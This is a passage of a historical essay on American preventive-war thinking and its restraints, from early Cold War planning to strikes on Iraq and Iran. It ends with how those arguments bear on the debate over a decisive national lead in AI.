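Project Control hired dozens of intellectuals as consultants, including the Soviet specialist Merle Fainsod, the Japan specialist Edwin Reischauer, the economist Walt Rostow and Clyde Kluckhohn, who directed Harvard's Russian Research Center. But Kluckhohn started work in September 1953, after Sleeper had briefed the Pentagon on the concept, and Sleeper wanted the scholars mainly to criticise his officers' drafts. In December 1953 the general in charge of air force research cancelled their contracts, apparently because a senator had complained about the air force doing social science. The head of the Air University won a thirty-day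 extension, and fourteen consultants came back. The sociologist Morris Janowitz, who was also a consultant, later criticised the project in *The Professional Soldier* for its poor grasp of political realities.

The project's several thousand pages may cite Burnham or the *Bulletin* somewhere. Nothing in its known origins points to either.

### The possible go-betweens

Karl Compton is the best-documented case of a civilian scientist putting his name to the idea. He chaired the Crossroads board, which told Truman to reconsider what counts as aggression, but it is less clear that he brought the idea with him. Ofstie, who served with him, had been a director of the US Strategic Bombing Survey, which published Anderson's definition of an act of war in 1947. The board finished its report in December of that year. The reasoning could easily have passed from one group of officers to another, with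 Compton agreeing to it, but Gentile does not say who drafted the passage, so this route is only plausible.

Von Neumann had better access to planners than any other advocate. He consulted for RAND, the research organisation the air force set up in 1946, and sat on the air force's Scientific Advisory Board. In 1953–54 he chaired a committee that urged the air force to speed up work on an intercontinental missile, and within months the air force made the missile a top priority. He clearly influenced weapons development, but it is not known whether he also argued for war in those meetings. Committees of this kind leave much unrecorded, so he could have done so even if their papers don't mention it.

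Burnham had the most varied contacts. According to *James Burnham*, an intellectual biography, he worked for the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, and wrote about Stalin's ambitions partly in preparation for the Yalta conference of 1945. *The Struggle for the World* came out early in 1947, so Compton's board could have read it. Time's *The War Without a Name* later called the book "memorable" and recalled how it had shocked people who believed good will could unite the world. Burnham's work for the CIA came too late to influence the board's report, since Powerbase's *James Burnham* dates his full-time consultancy to October 1949.

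Burnham stayed at the CIA until 1953, where he mostly thought up propaganda. He proposed an exhibition in Rome on the persecution of priests, wanted to spread Lenin's criticism of Stalin on the anniversary of Lenin's death, and suggested planting a rumour of revolts for Stalin's birthday. In "Psychological Warfare or Else", a paper he wrote there, he argued that psychological warfare was the only alternative to the atomic bomb, which is close to the opposite of recommending an atomic attack. He also lectured regularly at the Air, National and Naval War Colleges. In September 1951, he told officers at the Naval War College that the Communists' real goal was a world monopoly of power (*James Burnham*). An officer could easily conclude from this that war was inevitable, but by then Anderson had been out of his post for a year.

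Burnham more plausibly influenced officials through his case for freeing Eastern Europe instead of merely containing the Soviet Union. Allen Dulles asked for a copy of his *Containment or Liberation* in 1953, and a senator told the incoming ambassador to Moscow to read it. The talk of rolling back communism in Eisenhower's 1952 campaign encouraged Sleeper. Burnham had helped to popularise such talk, so some of Project Control's political aims may derive indirectly from him, though the atomic offensive meant to enforce them had other sources.

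Brodie's letter to Anderson came too late to have taught the general anything, but Brodie began working with the military soon afterwards. Zellen calls him one of the first civilian defence intellectuals to do so. Vandenberg brought him in to look at bombing targets before he joined RAND in 1951. However, Brodie is known for bringing the military ideas about deterrence rather than preventive war.

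Much the same is true of RAND. Its best-known study of the early 1950s, led by Albert Wohlstetter, warned that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers at their overseas bases, and recommended ways to protect them so that they could retaliate. A general who believed the warning might equally have decided to strike first. RAND also depended on air force money, so it is hard to say whether its analysts persuaded their patrons or wrote for people who already agreed.

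Russell had no comparable access in Washington. In his one known exchange with military planners, British strategists changed his mind about the timing of a war.

### Two cases where experts moved the state

On 2 August 1939 Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Szilard had largely drafted. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and hinted that Germany was already at work. It asked only that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore, and help find money for experiments. Roosevelt set up a committee, which began with $6,000.

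The letter shows what kind of evidence can establish influence: a date, named authors, a recipient and an official response that plainly followed from it. But a famous letter may achieve little by itself. In the comments on his essay *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) notes that the United States did very little until 1941, when Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, came over to press American colleagues. Vannevar Bush, who had access to Roosevelt, then took the matter to him, and Roosevelt approved a serious programme on 9 October. The physicists needed an insider and an ally's research before the government committed itself.

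The second case began in the autumn of 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later, a committee that Eisenhower had appointed under H. Rowan Gaither, RAND's chairman, reported that the United States might soon be vulnerable to a disarming missile attack. The committee asked for about $44 billion over five years for missiles, protection of the bombers and fallout shelters. Nitze, who had rejected preventive war in NSC-68, was one of the main drafters. Eisenhower thought the committee was too alarmed and refused to build the shelters, but he sped up the missile programmes. Journalists and politicians were soon talking about a "missile gap".

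Belfield argues that both efforts rested on mistakes about the rival. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full bomb programme because it would take three or four years and the war economy could not spare the materials or workers. American intelligence had expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960, but it turned out to have hardly any. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, recalled a 1961 estimate of four Soviet missiles against about forty American ones. The analysts had sincerely believed in the threat. Ellsberg and a colleague, both in their twenties, had not joined RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect. Belfield's estimates, which are necessarily guesses, are that the atomic scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade and that the missile scare advanced the missile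 build-up by about five years.

One reader replied that this was hindsight. Nobody in 1939 could rule out a German bomb, and the reader thought people facing such uncertainty should weigh the possible outcomes, including a murderous regime with a nuclear monopoly. Belfield largely agreed, having already written that the scientists were arguably right given what they knew. The two then co-wrote *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in which they call the scientists "surely right" to have pushed for the project in 1942 and mainly regret the lack of better intelligence.

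Another reader objected that Belfield had picked two cases of overestimation and said little about the opposite error. American officials, for example, expected the Soviet Union to need much longer than four years to build a bomb, an error Russell did not make. Belfield conceded that his essay, which he had meant as a cautionary tale, could not show which mistake is more common.

His argument seems strongest on what happened once the truth was available. By late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat saw that there was no German bomb to deter, and he left Los Alamos, the only scientist to resign from the project for that reason. The United States also did not slow its missile programme after the estimates collapsed in 1961. By then the programmes had staffs, budgets and supporters that no longer depended on the original reason.

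Influence is easier to trace when the belief was mistaken. Germany had no atomic bomb, so somebody's belief in one must have caused the Manhattan Project. The American lead over the Soviet Union, by contrast, really was shrinking, and officers could see that for themselves, which makes it much harder to isolate anything the intellectuals added. The missile gap is a less clear example than the 1939 letter, because Ellsberg and his colleagues got their alarm from secret government estimates, some of them from the air force, and so to some extent were repeating the state's own figures back to it.

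### Why preventive war was a harder request

Szilard and Gaither proposed programs that a president could try out or adopt in part, which isn't possible with a preventive war. Roosevelt could spend $6,000 on the physicists' research and stop if it produced nothing useful. Eisenhower could fund the missiles Gaither recommended without funding the shelters.

The earlier inequality also shows this. For the atomic scientists, *C*-now was the cost of a research programme, while *C*-later was a world in which only Hitler had the bomb. Even a small chance of that world justified the research. For Anderson or von Neumann, *C*-now was a war, so the same caution about an uncertain rival did not lead to the same answer. Missile programmes also won supporters because their contracts benefited officers, companies and members of Congress, who had much less to gain from a plan to bomb Soviet factories.

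Project Control is a small test of this, because Sleeper's team asked both for things a budget could supply and for an atomic ultimatum, which it could not. They wanted radar aircraft to patrol close to Soviet territory, and the air defence command later adopted the idea. They also wanted purpose-built spy planes, and the United States soon had the U-2, though Sleeper's briefing may have had nothing to do with it. The government never issued the ultimatum. Von Neumann's record looks similar, in that he got the missile he wanted but not the attack on Moscow.

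The evidence that planners came to want preventive war because of Russell, Burnham or the atomic scientists is therefore weak. Planners had contact with these thinkers but are not known to have cited them, and at least some officers had already learned from an earlier source that bombers should strike first. It is plausible that public argument made such officers bolder or persuaded them that war was coming, and Burnham is the most likely person to have had that effect. The case for this more limited influence would be much stronger if someone found his book on an Air War College reading list from before 1950, or air force committee minutes that record von Neumann urging an attack.

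## Was it a norm or the military balance that prevented war?

The Crossroads board presented Truman with a case for striking first in 1947, and the Joint Chiefs' study group may have presented Eisenhower with a blunter one in 1954. Neither president attacked. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs until August 1949, so the usual explanation for the long nuclear peace, that each side feared the other's nuclear retaliation, does not cover the years before then. In *Nuclear Monopoly*, Quester (2000) asks what deterred the United States in those years.

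According to a review by Blackwell in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, his answer is that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. He also judged that such a war would have been "much less than the once-and-for-all solution" to the problem of nuclear weapons. Either reason could have been enough to prevent war. A country may hold back because it thinks a war would be wrong or because it expects the war to fail, and a historian sees the same result in both cases.

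In *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, Gavin calls explaining why something did not happen "a methodological nightmare". But the rival explanations imply different conditions under which a government would start a preventive war, and enough presidents have faced that choice since 1945 to allow some comparison.

### What each explanation implies

The political scientist Scott Silverstone gives most weight to the norm against preventive war. *Preventive War and American Democracy* (Silverstone 2007) argues that American politicians and citizens shared this norm for several decades after the Second World War. *Chinese Attitudes on Preventive War and the "Preemption Doctrine"* (Silverstone 2009) traces it to the First World War. Before 1914, most statesmen thought any sovereign state could go to war when it saw fit. In 1919 the Treaty of Versailles blamed Germany for a war that Silverstone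 describes as preventive, fought out of fear of a stronger Russia. After 1945, Americans could not easily start such a war because the Allies had just tried German leaders for waging aggressive war and hanged Hideki Tojo, who had insisted that Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in self-defense.

If this norm restrained presidents, we would expect them to have refused to strike even when a strike looked militarily attractive, and to have cited the norm in private as well as in public. We would also expect the choice of weapon to have made little difference to their decisions.

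In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Nina Tannenwald argues that a prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons developed after 1945. She claims that any explanation of their non-use must include the taboo, but not that the taboo explains most of it. Some of her best evidence comes from wars against countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, such as Iraq in 1991, when a small nuclear weapon used on troops in the desert might have killed few civilians. The taboo does not prohibit starting a war with conventional weapons.

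An American attack on the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1955 would have depended on atomic bombs, so it would have violated both the norm against preventive war and the norm against using nuclear weapons. This makes the two norms hard to tell apart in that period, but Henry Stimson's views help distinguish them. He had overseen the atomic bombing of Japan as secretary of war and continued to defend it, yet in 1947 he called the argument for preventive war against the Soviet Union "worse than nonsense".

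Trachtenberg gives the most weight to the military balance. In his account of the "wasting asset", American leaders were cautious in 1950 and 1951 because they felt vulnerable. They became readier to threaten and escalate from about 1952, as rearmament produced results, and grew cautious again around 1954 as Soviet nuclear forces improved. On this view, American leaders should have become less restrained as American strength grew.

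A president also needed other people's cooperation. Allies controlled many of the airfields, Congress had the constitutional power to declare war, and voters could punish a president who started one. If these people were the main obstacle, presidents should have been more willing to strike when they could act without them.

### A monopoly with few bombs

The American nuclear arsenal was small during the monopoly, according to figures the US government later declassified. The Soviet figures below are estimates by outside researchers.

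| End of year | American nuclear weapons | Soviet nuclear weapons (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |

The first joint war plan, drawn up in 1946, called for dropping 196 atomic bombs on twenty Soviet cities, but only nine bombs existed. The planners had no reliable information about the stockpile and wrongly assumed they would have plenty, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012). They also expected to lose up to 35 percent of the bombers. If 35 percent had been lost, all before reaching their targets, about six of the nine bombs would have arrived.

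Each bomb weighed around 10,000 pounds, so only the largest aircraft could carry one. The B-29 could not fly from the United States to Soviet cities and back, so planners wanted to launch it from Britain, Italy, India and China. The Pincher plan listed 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from Soviet satellites, against 17 Western ones.

By early 1949 the number of bombs in the plans was closer to the number in the real stockpile. One plan, Trojan, assigned 133 atomic bombs to seventy industrial centres, with eight for Moscow and seven for Leningrad. The first raid, with 25 bombs, would come on the ninth day of the war. A country that chose when to start the war could have prepared in advance and struck on the first day, but moving bombers to foreign bases might have warned Moscow.

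The Joint Chiefs had already asked a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon what an attack on seventy cities would achieve. In the Harmon Report of May 1949, the committee estimated that the Soviet Union would lose 30 to 40 percent of its industry and that 2.7 million people could die. It warned that the bombing could "validate Soviet propaganda" (quoted in Gentile) and unite the population rather than break the public's will to fight. The committee still considered an atomic offensive the only means of doing serious damage quickly.

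Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, reports that the Joint Chiefs then assumed in their emergency war plan, Offtackle, that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. Under that plan, the Western allies would be too weak to hold Western Europe, so they would try to keep Britain and North Africa and then fight their way back onto the continent, much as they had after 1942.

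These findings greatly weaken the case for striking under the earlier inequality, *p* > *C*-now / *C*-later + (1 − *q*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war in 1949 would have done half as much harm as a later one and had a 30 percent chance of ending the Soviet threat for good. The chance of a later war would then have to exceed 0.5 + 0.7, or 1.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, the inequality would not support striking even if a later war were certain.

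The military balance therefore explains much of Quester's puzzle. Although the Soviet Union could not bomb New York in 1948, it could probably have taken Paris, and a president responsible for Europe's defence was unlikely to accept that loss.

However, the shortage of bombs could restrain only those who knew about it. Many officers did not, and some may have favoured striking first partly because they thought the United States had far more bombs than it did. Truman knew because David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told him in April 1947 how few bombs were ready, which visibly shocked him.

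The shortage was also partly a choice. Reactor problems and the departure of scientists after the war slowed production, but the United States had also demobilised its forces and held down military spending. A government that planned to exploit its monopoly would probably have tried harder to build an arsenal while it lasted. The small stockpile is therefore some evidence that American leaders did not want a preventive war.

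### When the United States grew stronger

The military explanation fits the years after 1950 less well, because the United States did not attack even as its nuclear forces grew much stronger. By the end of 1954 it had nearly six times as many nuclear weapons as four years earlier, some of them far more powerful, and better aircraft to carry them. A navy captain who attended a Strategic Air Command briefing on its war plan in March 1954 had the impression that the Soviet Union would be "a smoking, radiating ruin at the end of two hours".

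Defenders of the military explanation can reply that the Soviet Union was getting stronger too. Even a few dozen surviving Soviet bombs could have destroyed London and Paris, and American planners could not be sure that none would reach the United States. After 1953 they also had to worry about Soviet thermonuclear weapons. This reply is good for 1954 and 1955 but weaker for 1952, when the Soviet Union had perhaps fifty bombs and few ways to deliver them to American cities.

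Trachtenberg's account fits the advocates of preventive war better than the presidents. Project Control and the Advance Study Group's paper both date from 1953–54, when American forces were very strong but officers expected their advantage to shrink. The military balance helps explain why these officers wanted to act then, but it explains less well why Eisenhower refused, since he knew the same facts.

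The United States also kept looking for ways to fight a nuclear war on better terms. In *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), Gavin argues that the country never permanently gave up seeking nuclear superiority. For about fifteen years after 1949, it tried to keep far more deliverable weapons than anyone else. When it accepted equal numbers in the 1970s, it invested in accuracy, missile defence and ways to track Soviet submarines. For decades, American leaders apparently wanted the ability to strike first, but they did not use it.

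Some of the best evidence for the norm against preventive war comes from early 1955, when China was threatening islands held by the Chinese Nationalists. According to Silverstone, Eisenhower's military advisers and John Foster Dulles repeatedly asked for preventive attacks on military facilities in southern China. Eisenhower told Dulles that it was often necessary to accept "heavy liabilities from a purely military standpoint" to avoid being the aggressor. He was speaking privately, about a country with no nuclear weapons, and he acknowledged that waiting had military disadvantages.

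Even here, Eisenhower had other reasons for caution. China was allied with the Soviet Union, and he needed the support of allies who would have objected to an attack. Leaders who worry about being seen as aggressors may be moved by conscience, concern for their reputations, or both. Silverstone notes that Mao Zedong thought violent conflict was inevitable but also resisted preventive war, because it would give the enemy the world's sympathy.

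Eisenhower seems to have been less attached to the nuclear taboo. In March 1955, during the same crisis, he told reporters that he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Two years earlier, as Holloway recounts, he had told the National Security Council that the "tabu" on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed". His complaint about an inhibition he did not fully share is good evidence that other people felt it.

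The nuclear taboo poorly explains why there was no preventive nuclear war before 1950. Cillessen cites an August 1945 poll in which 85 percent of Americans approved of the bombing of Japan. In September 1948 Truman endorsed a policy requiring the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, agrees that the American government opposed the taboo in the early nuclear age because it wanted to rely on the bomb for its security. She credits much of the taboo's growth to antinuclear movements, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons. By the 1960s the nuclear stalemate was reinforcing it.

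A broader possibility is that people no longer wanted to fight great wars. Tannenwald discusses a version of this argument by the political scientist John Mueller, who thinks major war between industrial countries was losing acceptance after 1918 and that nuclear weapons were irrelevant to this. She objects that many smaller wars took place, and that we still need to explain why nobody used nuclear weapons in them.

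Some advocates of striking first avoided calling it preventive war. General George Kenney, who led Strategic Air Command before Curtis LeMay, wrote to Vandenberg that the country should reconsider "what has been wrongly termed a preventive war", since "we are already at war". LeMay told a commanders' conference that the military should teach people that "we do not have to take the first blow", but added that he was not proposing to attack Russia tomorrow. These officers apparently expected that speaking plainly would count against them, as it did against Anderson when Vandenberg removed him.

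Allies were a more practical restraint. On 30 November 1950 Truman gave reporters the impression that General Douglas MacArthur might decide whether to use the atomic bomb in Korea. Clement Attlee went to Washington within days to seek assurances. Holloway writes that the NATO allies strongly opposed using the bomb there. They could refuse to let their airfields be used, and they would be the first to suffer if the war spread to Europe. In 1954 Radford's main doubt about Project Control was still that the allies would probably oppose it.

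The evidence on Congress is weaker. Truman had gone to war in Korea without asking Congress for a declaration, so a president might have tried to launch a preventive attack the same way. But such an attack would have been much harder to defend as a response to someone else's aggression, and asking Congress for permission would have given up surprise.

American military weakness was probably enough to rule out preventive war before 1950. After that, American leaders seem to have held back because they feared retaliation, worried that their allies would object and believed their country should not start such a war. The surviving evidence does not show which of these reasons mattered most to Eisenhower.

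### Cuba and China

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. The United States had more than 25,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had a little over 3,000. On the first day of meetings, most of President John Kennedy's advisers leaned towards an air strike. The president's brother Robert, the attorney general, wrote in a note that he now knew how Tojo had felt when planning Pearl Harbor. Three days later Robert told the group that a sneak attack was not in the country's traditions and that thousands of Cubans would die without warning.

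Robert Kennedy was less consistent than this suggests. On the first day he also asked whether the United States could find a pretext, such as to "sink the *Maine* again or something". The *Maine* was an American warship whose explosion in Havana harbour helped to start a war with Spain in 1898. At that point he may have cared more about how an attack would look than about whether it would be aggression.

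Kennedy also had military reasons to hesitate. The head of Tactical Air Command told him that a strike was not certain to destroy every missile, and the Soviet Union might have responded by taking West Berlin. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. The Pearl Harbor comparison probably made advisers look harder for an alternative to a strike, but Kennedy might have chosen the blockade without it.

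China is a better test, because it could not retaliate against the United States with nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied how to stop its nuclear programme, including by bombing. In July 1963 Averell Harriman, in Moscow to negotiate a treaty on nuclear testing, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about restraining China, but Khrushchev was not interested. In April 1964 Robert Johnson of the State Department's planning staff concluded that a Chinese bomb would not greatly change the balance of power, that the United States might not know where all the facilities were, and that an unprovoked attack would do the United States serious political damage.

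On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather see a Chinese nuclear test than launch an unprovoked, unilateral attack "at this time". China tested its first bomb a month later. Silverstone thinks Johnson feared the political damage an attack would cause at home and abroad. Johnson was also seven weeks from an election and was campaigning as the candidate of restraint.

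The planning staff judged that waiting would do little harm and that a strike had a low chance of success, which would have been reason enough not to attack even without a norm. Its judgement that the United States could live with a Chinese bomb looks right in hindsight. President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, and the two countries have not fought a war since China got the bomb.

### Israel's attacks on reactors

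On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad with French help. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The United States joined the rest of the UN Security Council in condemning it, and Silverstone writes that the Reagan administration co-sponsored the resolution with Iraq. The norm was still strong enough for the United States to rebuke an ally, but it had not stopped Israel from destroying the reactor.

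Saddam Hussein then expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered its size only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Historians disagree about whether Iraq would have moved faster with the reactor, which was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs. Silverstone has called it the "preventive war paradox" when an attack backfires like this. In the Carnegie Council interview *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), he said that most countries that attacked to avert a greater danger ended up creating it, because they left their rival wanting revenge.

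Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 is harder to fit into that pattern. Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had declined to bomb it because American intelligence could not confirm that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. Israel kept quiet about the raid, which allowed Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to deny that there had been a reactor and avoid retaliating. Syria did not rebuild the reactor, and few governments protested.

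The Syrian case is the strongest example for advocates of preventive force. The one important target had not started operating, and Syria had reasons to stay silent. A strike was likely to succeed and do little immediate harm, but few rivals have put so much of a weapons programme in one building.

### The 2002 strategy and the war in Iraq

In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's nuclear facilities at Yongbyon but decided against it because North Korea could have devastated Seoul in response. Silverstone finds that officials weighed the idea "without a hint" of the stigma it had carried for earlier presidents. North Korea agreed to freeze the programme that year, but it tested a bomb in 2006.

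Iraq could not threaten anything comparable. In January 1998 the Project for the New American Century, a small think tank in Washington, published a letter urging President Clinton to remove Saddam Hussein from power, by military action if diplomacy failed. Three years later, three of its eighteen signatories held senior posts in George W. Bush's administration, with Donald Rumsfeld as secretary of defense, Paul Wolfowitz as his deputy, and Richard Armitage as deputy secretary of state. Several other signatories joined the administration too.

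The administration's September 2002 national security strategy proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat", because terrorists and hostile states could use weapons of mass destruction without visibly preparing an attack. The administration called the new policy pre-emption, but Silverstone points out that it drew directly on the logic of preventive war. Like Anderson's supporters in 1950, Armitage set *p* at 1 when he said that the pursuit of such weapons brought about "the inevitability that they will be used against us or our interests" (quoted in Record 2003).

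An argument that people outside government had published in 1998 became policy when the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. The arguments of Russell and Burnham never became policy. The Iraq advocates did not need to persuade strangers, because they took office themselves. But several had formed their views while serving in earlier administrations, so they were hardly outsiders in the way Russell was. They also might not have got their war without the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, which made officials and voters much less willing to tolerate a distant threat.

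In a study summarised in Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2005), Silverstone analysed the October 2002 congressional debate on Iraq. He found that 22 percent of senators and 23 percent of representatives explicitly rejected preventive war on normative grounds and refused to approve a war without an imminent threat, which was the main reason opponents gave. About 70 percent of the war's supporters in each chamber linked Iraq to future terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction, though most supporters acknowledged that this threat was hard to prove and not immediate.

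The invasion succeeded in the narrow sense that Saddam Hussein's government fell within weeks. But American inspectors then found no stockpiles of such weapons, so the danger the invasion was supposed to remove was mostly absent. The war and the insurgency that followed killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

Many people worried that other states would copy the American example. In November 2008 Silverstone interviewed 120 graduate students and 18 academics at a university in Changsha, along with a Chinese general and some of his colleagues. They overwhelmingly rejected the American doctrine and saw it as aggression. This was a small group talking to an American visitor, as Silverstone partly acknowledges, and their views are weak evidence of what China's leaders would do if they felt threatened.

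### Iran since June 2025

By the 2016 presidential campaign, American politicians could promise preventive attacks without provoking much debate. Hillary Clinton said she would not hesitate to use force if Iran tried to get a nuclear weapon. An article in Military Strategy Magazine notes that her statement got wide coverage but that almost nobody debated whether such an attack was a good idea.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June American bombers struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel called its attack pre-emptive, but under the definitions used here it was preventive, because no Iranian attack was known to be imminent and American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a bomb. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the fighting and, near the end, at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire began on 24 June.

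President Donald Trump said that the attack had "obliterated" the sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

In late February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran attacked Israel and several Gulf states and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz before a ceasefire in April. The first war had not resolved the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. Opponents of preventive war had long warned that attackers would have to strike again, and the United States and Israel did so within nine months.

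### Which restraints held, and how they could fail

The United States has never launched a preventive attack on a country that already had nuclear weapons. It has been much less restrained with countries that could do it little harm. The main exception was China in 1964, when American officials doubted both that they could destroy its nuclear programme and that they needed to. Fear of retaliation has therefore been the most consistent restraint, but it does not protect weak states.

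That fear might not prevent war if a government believed it could disarm its rival. According to *Rethinking the Bomb*, American advances in the late Cold War left Soviet leaders uncertain that their forces would always survive a first strike. A country with such doubts may be tempted to attack early, so one side's growing advantage can make both sides less cautious.

The norm against preventive war seems to have had considerable influence in the 1950s and much less by 2003. Silverstone's survey of November 2003 suggests why the norm is easy to set aside. Asked in general terms, 76 percent of Americans agreed that the United States should not attack countries that posed no imminent threat. When asked about another country developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, 50 percent supported using force and 43 percent opposed it. For Iran, suspected of developing nuclear weapons, the figures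 were 47 and 43 percent. Republicans were far more willing than Democrats to support force in these cases, perhaps partly because a Republican was president.

A norm gives little protection if people accept it in general but drop it when they hear about a particular enemy, because real proposals always involve a particular enemy. Leaders can also redefine aggression, as the Crossroads board suggested in 1947, or imminence, as the Bush administration did in 2002.

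The taboo on nuclear weapons has lasted better, as none of the attacks on Iraq, Syria or Iran used them. But IGCC's *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* describes how a moral argument could undermine it. If a small, precise nuclear weapon would kill fewer people than a conventional campaign, a leader could present using it as the humane choice. The taboo also would not restrain a government that could disable a rival without nuclear weapons.

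Allies and legislatures have the most influence when an attack needs a long build-up, foreign airfields or a large army. In 1946 American planners needed bases on three continents to reach Soviet cities. But in June 2025 the bombers that struck Iran's nuclear sites flew from Missouri and back, and Trump had not asked Congress to authorise the attack.

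## The cases for and against seeking a decisive lead in AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom treated the American nuclear monopoly as a chance at world domination that the United States did not take. He wrote that it might have struck or threatened any country that tried to build a bomb, or used its arsenal to bargain for a world government without vetoes. He named Russell and von Neumann as supporters of the first option, and thought it perhaps a sign of progress that such a threat now seemed silly or obscene. The nuclear arguments therefore entered the AI debate through at least one influential book, though Bostrom presented them as history without recommending them.

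Bostrom asked whether one project could get far enough ahead in developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field, to dominate everyone else. He thought this depended mainly on how long AI would take to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If it took days, two projects would probably not be making the transition at the same time, and whoever started first would win. If it took decades, several projects would make the transition together. If it took months or years, either outcome was possible. A winner could form a singleton, his term for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" (quoted in Amadori and colleagues).

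He also gave reasons why people with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it. They might dislike the risk, quarrel among themselves or be unsure that they had it. American planners in 1946 faced a similar uncertainty, because they did not know how many bombs their own country owned. In 2025 Bostrom made the case for letting companies with investors from many countries build superintelligence, as an alternative to a secret government project. Rivals would then own shares in the companies building the technology they feared.

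People want a lead in AI for different purposes. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei want the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China, and both also describe a lead as something that could be traded away in a negotiation. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about a single act by whoever first controls a powerful AI.

### A lead for the United States and its allies

Aschenbrenner worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control superintelligence. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised concerns about the company's security, according to a course page at Aalborg University. Two months later he published an essay, *Situational Awareness*, whose chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues for an American lead.

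Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could do decades of military research in a few years. He illustrates the effect of such a gap with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was some 20 to 30 years ahead in equipment such as guided bombs, stealth aircraft and tank sights. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress were very fast.

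He did not expect the United States to keep its lead without effort. He wrote in 2024 that China could already make adequate chips and had added about as much electricity capacity in the previous decade as the United States had in total. He thought it could also steal American algorithms or finished models, because security at the laboratories was so poor. He feared that a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever, since robot soldiers and police would never mutiny. He admitted that he did not know what the Chinese government intended. Russell had similarly told Einstein that the right policy toward the Soviet Union was the same whether it meant to attack or to defend itself.

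Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for safety reasons. He argues that developers may need to stop for six months at a critical moment to check that they can control what they have built. A country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to do this, while a country only two months ahead would lose its lead. The nuclear advocates had no equivalent argument, because a hastily built atomic bomb posed no risk of taking over the country that built it.

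In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, deny chips to its adversaries and build powerful AI quickly. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share its benefits with countries that supported the coalition, an offer he compared to Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. As more countries joined, he argued, the remaining adversaries would be better off giving up the competition than facing a stronger opponent. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had gained when the Soviet Union collapsed.

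Three months later Amodei argued that export controls on chips could leave only the United States and its allies with the best AI. He said it was unclear whether this would last, but that a temporary lead might become a "durable advantage". In January 2026 he published a second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, about the dangers of AI. He still wanted to keep chips from China and to arm democracies with AI, but he ruled out uses that would make them more like their adversaries, such as mass surveillance of their own citizens. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

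Aschenbrenner, meanwhile, founded an investment fund that came to manage more than $1.5 billion. Both men stand to gain if governments and investors act on their arguments. That does not make the arguments wrong, but a lead in AI has the same political attraction as the missile programmes of the 1950s, because many people can earn money from it before anyone has to decide what it is for. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked his forecasts and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For instance, Aschenbrenner had expected the United States to tighten security, but it had loosened its export controls.

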